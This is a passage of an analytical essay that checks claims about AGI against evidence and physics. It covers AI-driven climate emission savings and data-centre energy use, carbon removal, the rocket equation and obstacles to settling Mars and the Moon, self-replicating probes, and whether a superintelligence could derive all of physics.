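The estimated savings from AI are 1.8 billion tonnes in electricity, 0.5 to 0.6 billion in vehicles, and 0.9 to 3.0 billion in meat and dairy. More than half of the top estimate depends on food. To reach it, alternative proteins would have to win 27 to 50% of the market by 2035, compared with 8 to 14% without AI. That looks very optimistic for a change in what billions of people eat. The electricity figure assumes that AI can get up to 20% more power from the same solar and wind capacity. AI can't increase the amount of sunlight, so the gain has to come from things like better forecasts and less power wasted when the grid can't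 take it.

The paper is peer-reviewed, but outsiders have to request the data from Systemiq, the consultancy where most of the team work, which controls access to it. The calculation also leaves out rebound effects, where people use more of something because it has become cheaper or more efficient. Scientific American notes that these effects could raise emissions, but also that the estimate could be too low because it covers only three sectors and current AI.

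From late 2023 until at least April 2025, Google said that AI could help cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030. For comparison, the whole European Union emits about 6% of the world's fossil CO2. The number came from a report that Google commissioned from BCG, a consulting firm. That report cited a 2021 BCG blog post, which attributed the number to the firm's "experience with clients", according to e-mc2.gr's *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing*, a copy of a Guardian article. BCG's guess may be reasonable, but nobody outside the firm can check it.

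| Estimate | Annual saving, billion tonnes | Year | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 1.4 (CO2 only) | 2035 | Savings from existing applications, if widely adopted |
| Stern and colleagues | 3.2–5.4 | 2035 | Market shares and efficiency in three sectors |
| BCG, for Google | 2.6–5.3 | 2030 | Consultants' experience with clients |
| PwC, for Microsoft | 1–2.5 | 2030 | Model of the whole economy |

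BCG's range and Stern's cover different sectors and years, so their overlap doesn't independently confirm either one. Even if Stern and colleagues are right, and no government has already included these savings in its plans, AI would make up only about a fifth to a third of the 2035 shortfall.

### What data centres add

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. The IEA expects this to reach 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary of its 2026 report. Consumption rose by 17% in 2025, and by 50% in AI-focused centres. The IEA put data-centre emissions at about 180 million tonnes of CO2 in its 2025 report, and now projects around 350 million in 2035. The totals include data centres that stream films or store email.

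The energy AI needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But people are also giving it much more demanding tasks. Making a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question.

On the IEA's numbers, existing AI applications could save about four times as much CO2 in 2035 as data centres emit. But the emissions are much more certain than the savings, because data centres emit whether or not anyone adopts the energy-saving software. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that energy companies are adopting AI slowly and that they told the IEA they lack digital skills, usable data and protection against cyberattacks. Stern and colleagues allow for far higher data-centre emissions than the IEA does, 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes, partly because they assume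 that each unit of electricity will be as dirty in 2035 as it was in 2022.

AI could raise energy demand more through economic growth than through data centres. The IEA estimates that AI could increase world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035 by making the economy grow faster. It puts the potential savings from well-documented uses of AI at about 3% of final energy consumption, so the two effects could roughly cancel out. Whether emissions then rise or fall would depend mostly on where the energy comes from. The IEA thinks energy policy and technology will affect demand much more than AI-driven growth does.

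### Joshi's 154 claims

*The AI Climate Hoax*, a February 2026 study by the energy analyst Ketan Joshi, examined the evidence behind 154 claims that AI benefits the climate. It found that 26% cited published academic research, 36% cited no evidence, and the rest relied on weaker sources, such as company websites. Most of the claims came from the IEA's 2025 report and from reports by Google and Microsoft. About a third of the IEA's claims cited academic papers, a third cited company websites and a third cited no evidence. Most of Google's and Microsoft's claims cited no evidence.

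Joshi also found that most of the claims were about "traditional" AI, meaning older and usually smaller machine-learning systems that do things like forecasting wind. He attributes most of the new environmental harm to generative AI, the kind behind chatbots and image generators. He didn't find a single case in which a popular tool such as Google's Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot had led to a "material, verifiable, and substantial" cut in emissions. Sasha Luccioni, who leads work on AI and climate at the AI company Hugging Face and took no part in the study, similarly distinguishes AI that is "good" for the planet from AI that is relatively bad for it.

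A Google spokesperson replied that the company bases its estimates on "a robust substantiation process grounded in the best available science" and has published its method. The reply is less convincing because the 5 to 10% figure didn't come from such a process. Microsoft declined to comment, and the IEA didn't respond, according to e-mc2.gr.

Environmental groups supported the study, and some went further than its findings. The study found that 74% of the claims cited no academic paper, and Friends of the Earth called those claims "unproven". But a claim without a citation can still be true. For example, a factory owner may know from the electricity bill how much a program saved. Joshi published his raw data, so others can check how he classified each claim.

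The distinction between kinds of AI weakens the common argument that the benefits of one kind justify building another. If a small forecasting program saves fuel at a power station, that is a reason to build more such programs, but it is little evidence for the benefits of a giant data centre. AGI would probably develop out of generative AI, though, and it might do things that no current system can. We can't learn whether it would from a study of claims about existing AI.

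### Fusion, materials and the grid

There is still technology left to invent. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the emissions cuts needed for net zero by 2050 will come from technologies that are still at the prototype or demonstration stage. The IEA lowered this to about 35% in its 2023 roadmap, which is still a large share.

Fusion, one of the two breakthroughs Hassabis has mentioned, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. In 2022 DeepMind and Swiss researchers showed an AI system could control the magnets that hold the hot fuel in place in an experimental reactor. The same year, a laser laboratory in California got more energy out of a fusion reaction than the lasers had delivered to the fuel, though the lasers drew roughly 100 times more from the grid than the reaction released. As of late 2026, no fusion plant supplies electricity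 to customers. AGI might find a better reactor design, but engineers would still have to build it, test how well its walls withstand years of radiation, and then build thousands more. Fusion would mainly produce electricity, which solar panels already produce cheaply, so it would be most useful in places with little sun or land, or for factories that need power day and night.

According to Stern and colleagues, Google DeepMind's AI system GNoME identified more than 2 million theoretical crystal structures, over 45 times as many as scientists had found before. Some could be useful in batteries or solar cells. But a chemist still has to make a crystal to confirm the prediction, and a battery also has to survive years of charging and be cheap to manufacture. As with Amdahl's law, finding candidates faster helps less and less once testing and manufacturing take up most of the time.

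Better control of the grid needs the least new science. AI can forecast supply and demand, spot failing transformers and help existing power lines carry more electricity. The IEA thinks this can help reduce the need for slow and expensive grid expansion. The difficulty is often access to data and equipment. Open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption, and much equipment has no digital connection. Without that access, an AGI wouldn't do much better than current software. Investors haven't shown much interest so far. An article by IEA analysts in RiEnergia, an Italian energy magazine, reports that only 2% of the money raised by energy start-ups has gone to companies focused on AI.

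### Removing ten billion tonnes a year

Carbon removal is especially important to the optimistic case because it could undo past emissions. Planting trees already removes a lot of CO2, but newer methods, such as machines that filter it from the air, have hardly begun. Julia Pongratz, who co-wrote the Global Carbon Budget, told dpa-AFX that a year of removal with the newer methods offsets about 30 minutes of fossil emissions. That works out to roughly 2 million tonnes of CO2.

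Suppose the world wanted machines to remove 10 billion tonnes a year, a little under a quarter of current emissions. The new methods would have to grow about 4,600-fold, which is just over 12 doublings. The laws of thermodynamics set a minimum for the energy this would take, because CO2 is thinly mixed into the air and separating a mixture takes work:

minimum energy per mole = R × T × ln(1/x)

Here *R* is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvin, and *x* is the share of CO2 in the air. At 25°C and the 2026 concentration of 427.7 parts per million, the minimum is 19.2 kilojoules per mole, or 0.44 gigajoules (GJ) per tonne. For 10 billion tonnes, that comes to about 1,200 TWh a year, or two and a half times what all data centres used in 2025.

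Real machines need far more energy. At 5 GJ a tonne, the same removal would take about 14,000 TWh. The IEA projects that 950 TWh will be 3% of the world's electricity demand in 2030, which implies a total of about 32,000 TWh. Carbon removal would need energy equal to 44% of that total. The comparison is rough because many designs use heat rather than electricity for much of this energy.

An AI system that designed a better filter could narrow the gap between 14,000 and 1,200 TWh, which would be extremely valuable. But no design could use less than the 1,200 TWh minimum or avoid handling the air. A cubic metre of air contains less than a gram of CO2, so even a perfect filter would have to process about 1.3 million cubic metres for every tonne. If the air moved through at two metres per second, the filters would need a total area of about 200 square kilometres, equal to a wall ten metres high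 and 20,000 kilometres long, or halfway around the Earth. People or robots would have to build the filters and then store CO2 weighing more than twice as much as all the oil the world pumps in a year.

Removing the CO2 would also cost $1 trillion a year, even at $100 a tonne, which is well below current prices for filtering it from the air. Buyers want only small amounts of CO2, for fizzy drinks and other products, so most of the money would have to come from governments or from companies that governments had forced to pay.

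### Would cheap technology remove the political obstacle?

The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather sees policy and investment, more than missing inventions, as the main obstacle to cutting emissions. On this view, AGI would add to a stock of good technology that people are already too slow to use. Stern and colleagues' model gives this some support, since they expect AI to have a minimal effect on how widely people adopt solar and wind power, because both are already cheap and attractive. They also note that Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2% of the investment in clean energy in 2023. Better panels wouldn't do much to change that if investment is low because lenders see African projects as risky.

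The opposing view is that climate politics is hard mainly because clean technology costs more. People who would never vote for a carbon tax will still buy the cheaper product. If AGI made clean steel, fuel and meat cheaper than the dirty versions, governments would have much less to argue about.

Solar power is the best test of this, and it offers evidence for both sides. Panels became so cheap that they spread much faster than official forecasters had expected. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025, about seven times what the IEA thinks existing AI applications could save in 2035. Power sector emissions fell by 0.9% in 2025. These changes happened under governments with very different political views, which suggests that a low price can drive much of the progress.

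Years of government subsidy helped make solar panels cheap. In the 2000s Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, which created a market, and Chinese authorities later supported the factories that supplied it. An AI system that invented a better panel in 1990 might have shortened this process, but somebody would still have had to buy the first, expensive panels.

The low price also hasn't been enough to bring total emissions down. Deng and colleagues found that fossil and industrial emissions rose by 0.7% in 2025 even as the power sector's fell. CSIRO expects growth in solar, wind and electric vehicles to offset about two thirds of the extra emissions from rising demand in 2026. We Demain reports that even with faster deployment, clean technologies would offset only 64 to 79% of such emissions by 2028. India is adding renewable power rapidly, but Financial Express' *Global CO2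 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026) reports that its fossil emissions should rise by 4.4% in 2026. An old coal plant that its owner has already paid for can keep running even after a cheap new solar farm is built.

AI companies face an obstacle that money and talent don't easily remove. Slow grid connections are holding up data centres in the United States, even though the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and have the most advanced AI and a strong motive to get electricity quickly. Some developers are turning to on-site gas generators, and the IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of this generation may power data centres by 2030. These companies would be the first to benefit if better AI could easily speed up permits and power lines.

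Cheap technology can probably get around political obstacles when it gives buyers something they already want for less money, as electric cars and better batteries do. This works less well for power lines that cross many people's land, and hardly at all for carbon removal, which has few buyers. This suggests that AGI would help the climate most by lowering the price of ordinary goods.

### Schmidt's bet

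Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, sees slow politics as a reason to rely on AI. "We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway," he said in 2024, adding that he would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than restrain its energy use. Global Warming Is Real's *How Big Tech Greenwashes AI's Climate Benefits* (2026) includes the remark in a list of greenwashing tactics, under "tactical fatalism".

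His premise is largely right if the goal is 1.5°C. The carbon budget will run out in less than four years at current emissions, and the United Nations declared in September 2026 that the world would miss the target within years, as Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) reports. But further emissions still matter, because a world that misses 1.5°C can still choose between 1.7°C and 2°C.

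How good a bet AI is depends on what people give up for it. If they only let data centres grow, the added warming is fairly small. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated in 2025 that data centres would add 3.5 billion tonnes of CO2 over the next decade, according to Bangkok Post's *Energy-hungry AI to prop up fossil fuels*. That is about one month of the world's current emissions, and it would warm the planet by about 0.002°C. If the extra computing power cut emissions by 0.35 billion tonnes a year, a quarter of the IEA's figure, it would offset the data centres' emissions in ten years.

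But only savings that need the extra computing power count. Many of those in the IEA's estimate come from small programs that would run without a boom in data centres. Elsayed-Ali (2025) also points out that data centres emit now while the benefits may come later, and worries that the planet could pass environmental tipping points in between. An extra 0.002°C is unlikely to push it past one by itself, though the risk would grow if data centres kept expanding on fossil power. Companies could avoid much of this conflict by running their data centres on clean electricity, though this would cause some delay.

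The bet becomes far riskier if governments also put off cutting emissions elsewhere. CO2 accumulates, so if cuts start later, they must be much faster to limit warming to the same level. The table compares five simple paths, all starting from 43.3 billion tonnes a year. Emissions stay level during any wait, then fall in a straight line to net zero. The temperatures come from the carbon budgets above.

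| Path | CO2 emitted before net zero, billion tonnes | Warming at net zero |
|---|---|---|
| Start now, take 30 years | 650 | 1.8°C |
| Start now, and AI makes cuts three times faster after 10 years | 460 | 1.7°C |
| Wait 10 years, then AI brings net zero in 10 | 650 | 1.8°C |
| Wait 10 years, then AI brings net zero in 20 | 870 | 1.9°C |
| Wait 10 years, AI doesn't help, take 30 years | 1,080 | 2.0°C |

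If the world waited ten years for AI to cut emissions, they would then have to fall three times as fast as with a steady start today to cause the same warming. That would mean replacing nearly all the world's coal plants, petrol cars and gas boilers in a decade, including many bought during the wait. If the replacement took 20 years, the world would emit about 220 billion tonnes more CO2 than with a steady start. Removing that CO2 from the air at 5 GJ a tonne would take about 300,000 TWh, or more than nine years of the world's electricity at the 2030 rate. Even at the thermodynamic minimum, removal would take most of a year's supply.

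Delaying climate action in the hope of AGI is worthwhile only if AGI arrives on time, people deploy its inventions at unprecedented speed, and waiting saves enough money to make up for the extra damage in the meantime. Waiting could save that much because clean technology tends to get cheaper. But solar panels got cheaper largely because people kept buying them, so their price would fall more slowly if everyone waited.

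Schmidt's choice between AI and restraint also leaves out the option of doing both. A government can support AI research and replace coal plants in the same year. If AI is then as useful as he hopes, the world warms by about 1.7°C, and if it isn't, by about 1.8°C instead of 2°C.

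## Could AGI make space settlement possible?

Settling space can mean landing a crew on another world, keeping an outpost there supplied from Earth, building a settlement there that could survive alone, or travelling to other stars. Astronauts landed on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972, so landing there again needs little new science. Nobody has done any of the other three.

| Goal | What is missing | Kind of obstacle |
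|---|---|---|
| Crewed landing on the Moon | A tested modern lander and, for SpaceX's version, refuelling in orbit | Hardware |
| Crewed landing on Mars | A way to land heavy ships, make fuel for the return and limit radiation | Hardware, money, time |
| Supplied outpost | Power, shielded housing, decades of funding | Hardware, money |
| Self-sustaining settlement | Evidence that children can grow up healthy in low gravity, reliable recycling of air and water, local industry, rules on land | Knowledge, hardware, money, time, law |
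| Travel to other stars | Spacecraft over a hundred times faster than any today, which also keep working for decades | Knowledge, hardware, money, time |

AGI would help most with knowledge and hardware design, and it could cut costs by replacing labour. It would do much less to shorten waiting times, and only governments can change the law.

### The rocket equation

A rocket has to carry the fuel it will burn later, and it burns extra fuel to carry it. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the formula for this in 1903:

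Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the change in speed, vₑ is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass before the burn and m₁ is its mass after it. Leaving low Earth orbit for Mars takes a burn of about 3.7 km/s, which is also about the exhaust speed of a good methane engine. The logarithm is therefore about 1, so the mass ratio m₀/m₁ is about 2.7. A ship that weighs 200 tonnes with its cargo needs 344 tonnes of propellant for that burn.

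The ratio grows exponentially with the change in speed. Reaching orbit from the ground takes about 9.4 km/s, for a ratio of nearly 13. To reach orbit and then leave for Mars on one load of fuel, the ship would need a ratio of 34, so 97% of its starting mass would be propellant. Engineers avoid this by dropping empty stages on the way up, or by refuelling in orbit. If each tanker brings up 100 tonnes, four tankers can supply the Mars burn. The Moon takes more fuel than Mars, although it is much closer. It has no air to slow a ship down, so a lander has to brake with its engines, and it also needs fuel to take off again. The total change in speed from Earth orbit is about 8 km/s, for a ratio of almost 9.

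AGI can't change this equation, but it might improve its inputs, such as exhaust speed. A nuclear engine with an exhaust speed of 9 km/s would lower the ratio for the Mars burn to 1.5. American engineers tested such engines on the ground in the 1960s, and no country has flown one since, so a lack of ideas was hardly the main obstacle.

Fuel is a small part of the cost of a rocket launch. The propellant for SpaceX's Falcon 9 costs a few hundred thousand dollars, while a launch sells for around $70 million. Most of the cost is in the hardware and the people who prepare it, which is why SpaceX wants to reuse the whole rocket. Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science, says in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* that fuel is the most expensive part of a launch, but taken literally, that is wrong.

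### Starship and Artemis in late 2026

Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, consists of a booster and an upper stage, also called Starship. On 14 November 2026 SpaceX caught an upper stage in the arms of its launch tower for the first time, about 22.5 hours after launch. Rediff's *SpaceX makes history, catches Starship returning from orbit* (2026) relays the company's account of the flight, which also put 26 satellites into orbit. The booster ran low on fuel on its way back, turned away from the tower and came down over the Gulf, where its self-destruct system blew it up. SpaceX had caught three boosters on earlier flights, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026). SpaceX has yet to recover both parts from the same flight or to fly an upper stage twice.

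SpaceX also hasn't refuelled a Starship in orbit, which the Moon and Mars plans both depend on. It expects to first transfer propellant between ships in early 2027 and to land on the Moon without a crew late that year, according to The Vanguard USA's *NASA: Starship to dock with Orion in Earth orbit*. In February its target for that landing was March 2027, Hi-News.ru's *Илон Маск отказался от Марса* (2026) reports, so the date slipped by more than half a year in about eight months.

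NASA's Moon programme, Artemis, uses NASA's own rocket and capsule to carry the crew, and a commercial lander for the last part of the trip. Artemis III should fly in mid-2027, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). Its four astronauts will spend 14 days in Earth orbit and practise docking with test versions of two landers, SpaceX's Starship and Blue Origin's Blue Moon (NASA, 2026). Artemis IV should then land astronauts on the Moon in 2028. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* reports that NASA will wait as long as it can before choosing between the landers, and that China aims to land its own astronauts by 2030. NASA's safety advisers worry that each company has to make only one uncrewed test landing before carrying astronauts.

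Kovac reports that NASA plans to complete a permanent Moon base, with a nuclear reactor, by 2032. If the landing and the base both happen roughly on time, AGI will have contributed little to either. They would fit a loose reading of Altman's "space colony", but they would not support his reason for expecting one.

Elon Musk's plans are much larger. *Elon Musk's plans to colonize space launches this year* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports that he moved SpaceX's focus from Mars to the Moon in 2026, and that he wants a city on the Moon within ten years and hopes to start sending cargo to Mars within seven. In August he told investors that robots would staff satellite factories on the Moon and that Starship would one day launch more than a million tons a year. At 100 tonnes per flight, that would take about 27 launches a day, whereas Starship's first 15 test flights took about three and a half years.

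### A launch window every 26 months

Earth goes round the Sun in 365 days and Mars in 687. The planets return to the same relative position after

1 / (1/365 − 1/687) ≈ 780 days

or about 26 months. A ship that leaves at the right point in this cycle can reach Mars in six to nine months on a reasonable amount of fuel. At other times it would need far more. Minfin's *Нова селенавтика* gives this as a reason for Musk's change of plan, since ships can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two.

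These windows limit how fast anyone can learn by trial. If SpaceX had been able to test Starship only once per window, its 15 flights would have taken 30 years. It can send many ships in one window and try a different design on each, but if they all share an unexpected flaw, it has to wait 26 months to test a fix. Landing is likely to reveal such flaws, because the heaviest rover landed on Mars weighs about a tonne and a Starship would weigh more than a hundred.

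Better thinking would achieve more with each attempt. For example, an AGI might use simulations to find flaws that human engineers would discover only from a crash. But an AGI that arrived in early 2030 would get only three launch windows to Mars by the end of 2035. Doctors would learn even more slowly than engineers, since a crew's round trip takes two to three years because they have to wait on Mars for the planets to line up again.

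### Living there

Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, started work on *A City on Mars* (2023) as enthusiasts for space settlement. They came to think settlement is much further off than its supporters claim, largely because nobody has done the necessary biological research. Most of what doctors know about health in space comes from fit adults in low Earth orbit, where the planet's magnetic field keeps out much of the radiation.

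Radiation is probably the easiest of the problems they discuss. In 2014, Hassler and colleagues used readings from a detector on NASA's Curiosity rover to estimate that a round trip to Mars with 500 days on the surface would expose a person to about one sievert. NASA's career limit for an astronaut is 0.6 sieverts. A settler living on the surface without protection would receive about 0.23 sieverts a year, roughly 100 times the natural level on Earth. Robots could cover the roof with a few metres of soil, which would stop most of the radiation.

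Low gravity is harder to deal with. The Moon has 17% of Earth's gravity and Mars 38%. Weightless astronauts on the International Space Station lose about 1% of their hip bone density each month unless they exercise hard. Nobody knows whether Martian gravity is enough to prevent this, because the longest anyone has spent in low gravity is three days, on the Moon. Hayashi and colleagues (2023) kept mice at lunar gravity in a centrifuge on the station. The mice's leg muscles didn't shrink, but some of the fibres still changed type.

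Even less is known about reproduction. Wakayama and colleagues (2023) grew mouse embryos on the International Space Station for four days, and some developed normally. A mouse pregnancy takes about three weeks, and no mammal is known to have gone from conception to birth in space. An AGI could choose the animal experiments well, but even if they succeeded, it would still have to wait about twenty years to find out whether children born on Mars become healthy adults.

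Some of this research could start now. A space station with a radius of 85 metres that turned twice a minute would reproduce Martian gravity, and generations of mice could live in it. No space agency has built one, for lack of money and interest.

A self-sustaining settlement also has to recycle nearly everything. From 1991 to 1993, eight people lived in Biosphere 2, a sealed 1.3-hectare complex of greenhouses in Arizona. They grew most of their food but were often hungry. Over 16 months the oxygen in the air fell from 21% to about 14%, until the managers pumped more in. Microbes in the rich soil were using up oxygen, and the concrete was absorbing carbon dioxide that plants would have turned back into oxygen. Lunar Palace 1, a sealed habitat in Beijing, did better in 2017 and 2018, when volunteers took turns living there for 370 days and recycled about 98% of their materials. An AGI with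 a good chemical model might have foreseen the trouble with the concrete, but people would still want to see a system run for years before raising children in it.

Recycling matters most where water is scarce. Channel 24's *Місто Ілона Маска на Місяці може залишитися без води* describes a study of how long the Moon's ice would last a city of a million people. Without strict recycling, a billion tonnes would last just over two years, and the real reserves could be 20 to 30 times smaller. If the city recycled 98% of its water, it would need only a fiftieth as much new water, and the billion tonnes would last a little over a century. Even then, the smaller reserves would run out in about four or five years. Good engineering could raise the recycling rate, but a city without enough ice would still need another source of water.

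The Weinersmiths also spend much of the book on law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space and makes them responsible for what their companies do there. A small base can operate under these rules, much as research stations operate in Antarctica. A city whose residents want to own land and govern themselves would probably need a new agreement. An AGI could draft one in seconds, but that would not make the United States and China more likely to sign it.

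They advise doing the research first and settling later, with many people at once. Someone who expects AGI soon could easily accept this, since waiting loses little if much better technology is coming.

### Machines that copy themselves

The best argument that AGI could bring about large settlements relies on machines that build copies of themselves from local materials. People call them von Neumann machines, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the theory in the 1940s. They would extend the industrial explosion to places with no workers.

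Infobae's *El video que hace real el sueño de Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk has suggested Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, could become the first such machine. But to copy itself, a robot would need mines, smelters, power stations and a chip factory, so a whole industrial system would have to reproduce. AGI could also help most here. Musk has estimated that a self-sustaining city on Mars needs about a million people, partly because modern industry depends on so many specialists. If AI and robots did their work, a much smaller group might be enough.

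How quickly such a system could grow depends on its doubling time, and nobody has built anything that could show what doubling time is realistic. Growing from 100 tonnes of equipment to a million tonnes takes just over 13 doublings, which is about 13 years if each takes a year and 66 if each takes five. Minfin reports that David Holz, the founder of the AI company Midjourney, has modelled a small industrial base on the Moon that starts in 2030 and doubles every year. In his model, it would use as much energy as the Sun gives off by 2098. Musk replied that growth would be faster until it ran into physical limits. By contrast, the engineer Robert Freitas designed a self-copying probe in 1980 that would have needed 500 years to make one copy, largely because it would have collected fuel so slowly.

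The machines would also have to make nearly all of their own parts. If a lunar factory had to import just 1% of its mass, in parts such as computer chips, growing by a million tonnes would require 10,000 tonnes from Earth, or 100 Starship loads. That would be affordable, but the settlement would still depend on Earth.

### *Eternity in six hours*

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) examined how far self-copying machines could spread within the limits of known physics. They argued that people could launch probes to every galaxy that is still within reach, using a modest part of the solar system's resources. The paper is mainly about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if life is common. If spreading between galaxies is easy, their absence is even harder to explain.

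Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task. Because nature contains intelligence and things that reproduce, they treat AI and self-replicating machines as plausible "over the next few millennia".

The plan starts with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and launch the material into space, where it becomes mirrors and generators in orbit around the Sun. These beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material, and that each batch takes five years to process. Under these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four.

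The finished swarm of collectors surrounds the Sun, which gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Electromagnetic launchers turn half of the captured energy into motion. Each probe carries a replicator, the part that will build copies, and a rocket to slow it down on arrival. Sending fusion-powered probes to 762 million galaxies, two to each, takes 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules:

time = 1.37 × 10³⁰ / (3.8 × 10²⁶ × 1/3 × 1/2) ≈ 21,600 seconds

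That is the six hours in the title.

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of one probe | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The short times depend on a replicator that weighs 30 grams, including its AI and its arms. Armstrong and Sandberg defend this by pointing out that an acorn weighing a gram can grow into an oak. The 500-tonne version comes from Freitas's more conservative design. Even 11,400 years is short compared with the age of a galaxy, so their point about aliens still holds, but it is far longer than a human lifetime.

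They say that the weakest parts of the plan are the rockets' efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies. Both affect the result exponentially. If the fission rocket were half as efficient as they assume, the mass of a probe would rise from about 31 tonnes to about 9,600. They would send 40 of the fastest probes to each galaxy because dust would destroy most of them. With ten times as much dangerous dust, their formula would require hundreds of trillions of probes for the most distant galaxies.

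The paper makes a good case that no known law of physics rules out settling other galaxies, but it offers little support for any particular date. AGI would provide one of the two technologies the paper assumes, and might help to invent the other. The plan still begins with a fully automated mine on Mercury, where no spacecraft has made a soft landing.

### How far a start in 2030 could get

A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, or 30,000 km/s, would have ½mv² = 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules of kinetic energy per kilogram, about 125 gigawatt-hours. Even with no losses, all the electricity that data centres used in 2025 could bring less than four tonnes up to that speed. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a ship with families on board would weigh thousands of tonnes. Accelerating 1,000 tonnes would take around four years of the world's electricity at the 2030 rate. To stop, a ship with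 the fusion rocket in their paper would need 2.3 tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrived, which would raise the total for 1,000 tonnes arriving to about 13 years of electricity.

The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light years away. A probe that left in 2030 at a tenth of light speed would get there in 2072, and its first signal from there would reach Earth around the end of 2076. Voyager 1, which is leaving the solar system at 17 km/s, would take about 75,000 years to cover the same distance. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so crossing it takes at least 100,000 years by Earth's clocks, and a million at a tenth of light speed.

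Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, mocked Hassabis's remark that colonizing the galaxy would begin in 2030, asking readers to imagine that AGI arrived within a year. Wilkins's skepticism is justified even on that assumption. An AGI might quickly design a better engine, but a ship would still have to cross the distance between stars, and it could not travel faster than light. Colonization could begin in 2030 only in a very loose sense of "begin".

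### Reasons to send people

Capable robots would make settlement easier, but they would also remove many of the practical reasons for it. Radio signals take 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, which is one reason to want a geologist there, but an AI system on a rover can make decisions without waiting for instructions from Earth. In October 2026 Aerospace America reported on a paper which found that the first autonomous planning system to run on another planet had made a rover more productive. Robots also need no food, air or return trip.

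Jim Cantrell, who was on SpaceX's founding team, told Zimmerman that robots will build the settlement before people arrive. If so, people won't be needed for the work. They may go anyway because they want to live there, and in a world as rich as Altman expects, that could be enough. Antarctica is a reason for some caution, because nobody has built a self-sustaining town there, even though it has air, water and normal gravity and thousands of people work there every summer.

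The remaining practical reason to settle space is that a settlement that could live without Earth would preserve humanity if a disaster struck here. Adam Becker, a science writer who trained as an astrophysicist, argues against this idea in *More Everything Forever* (2025), a book about the futures that technology billionaires promise. He says Earth was a better place to live than Mars even after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, because it kept its air, water and magnetic field. He also thinks that dreams of endless growth in space distract people from problems they could solve now.

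Supporters can reply that even an unpleasant refuge would work if it were separate enough that one disaster couldn't kill everyone. That is a fair answer for disasters that spread from person to person, such as an engineered plague. For an asteroid or a nuclear war, well-stocked bunkers on Earth would protect more people for far less money. An outpost that depended on supplies from Earth wouldn't help, because its residents would die soon after the supplies stopped. Mars would also be a poor refuge from a hostile superintelligence, since anything able to build the settlement could reach it.

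Becker's criticism is strongest against plans to settle space by a particular date. It is weaker against the claim that people could ever live in space, because his examples of harsh conditions describe Mars as it is today, without the machines an AGI might one day put there.

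## Could a superintelligence derive all of physics, even in principle?

"All of physics" can mean the fundamental laws, the measured numbers in those laws, or everything that follows from them, and a superintelligence would face different limits with each. These limits apply even though physics requires little construction and few permits, which makes it look like the easiest of Altman's three triumphs for a machine that mainly thinks.

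### Laws, constants and consequences

The best laws so far are general relativity and the Standard Model, but nobody has joined them in a theory that experiments support. Both contain numbers that no theory explains. Hawking (2002), in *Godel and the End of Physics*, counted 24 of them in the Standard Model. Other physicists count from 19 to about 26, depending mostly on how they treat neutrinos, very light particles that rarely interact with anything.

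A deeper theory might explain all of these numbers, but some could be accidents. In 1596 the astronomer Johannes Kepler tried to derive the distances between the planets from the five regular solids of Greek geometry. He failed because those distances depend on how the solar system happened to form. If some constants are also accidents, reasoning alone can't produce them and someone has to measure them. The same goes for the universe's initial state. Kiefer (2023) points out in *Gödel's undecidability theorems and the search for a theory of everything* that since Newton's time physicists have separated the laws from such starting conditions, which the laws don't determine.

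Working out the consequences of the laws is a much larger task. In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson argued that someone who has reduced everything to simple laws can't necessarily start from those laws and reconstruct the world. Large collections of particles behave in ways that take new concepts to understand. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, are an example. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered them in 1911, and by the late 1920s physicists had the equations that govern electrons in a metal, but they didn't work out until 1957 that the electrons move in pairs. Another family of superconductors, discovered in 1986, still has no agreed explanation, although few physicists think it involves new fundamental laws.

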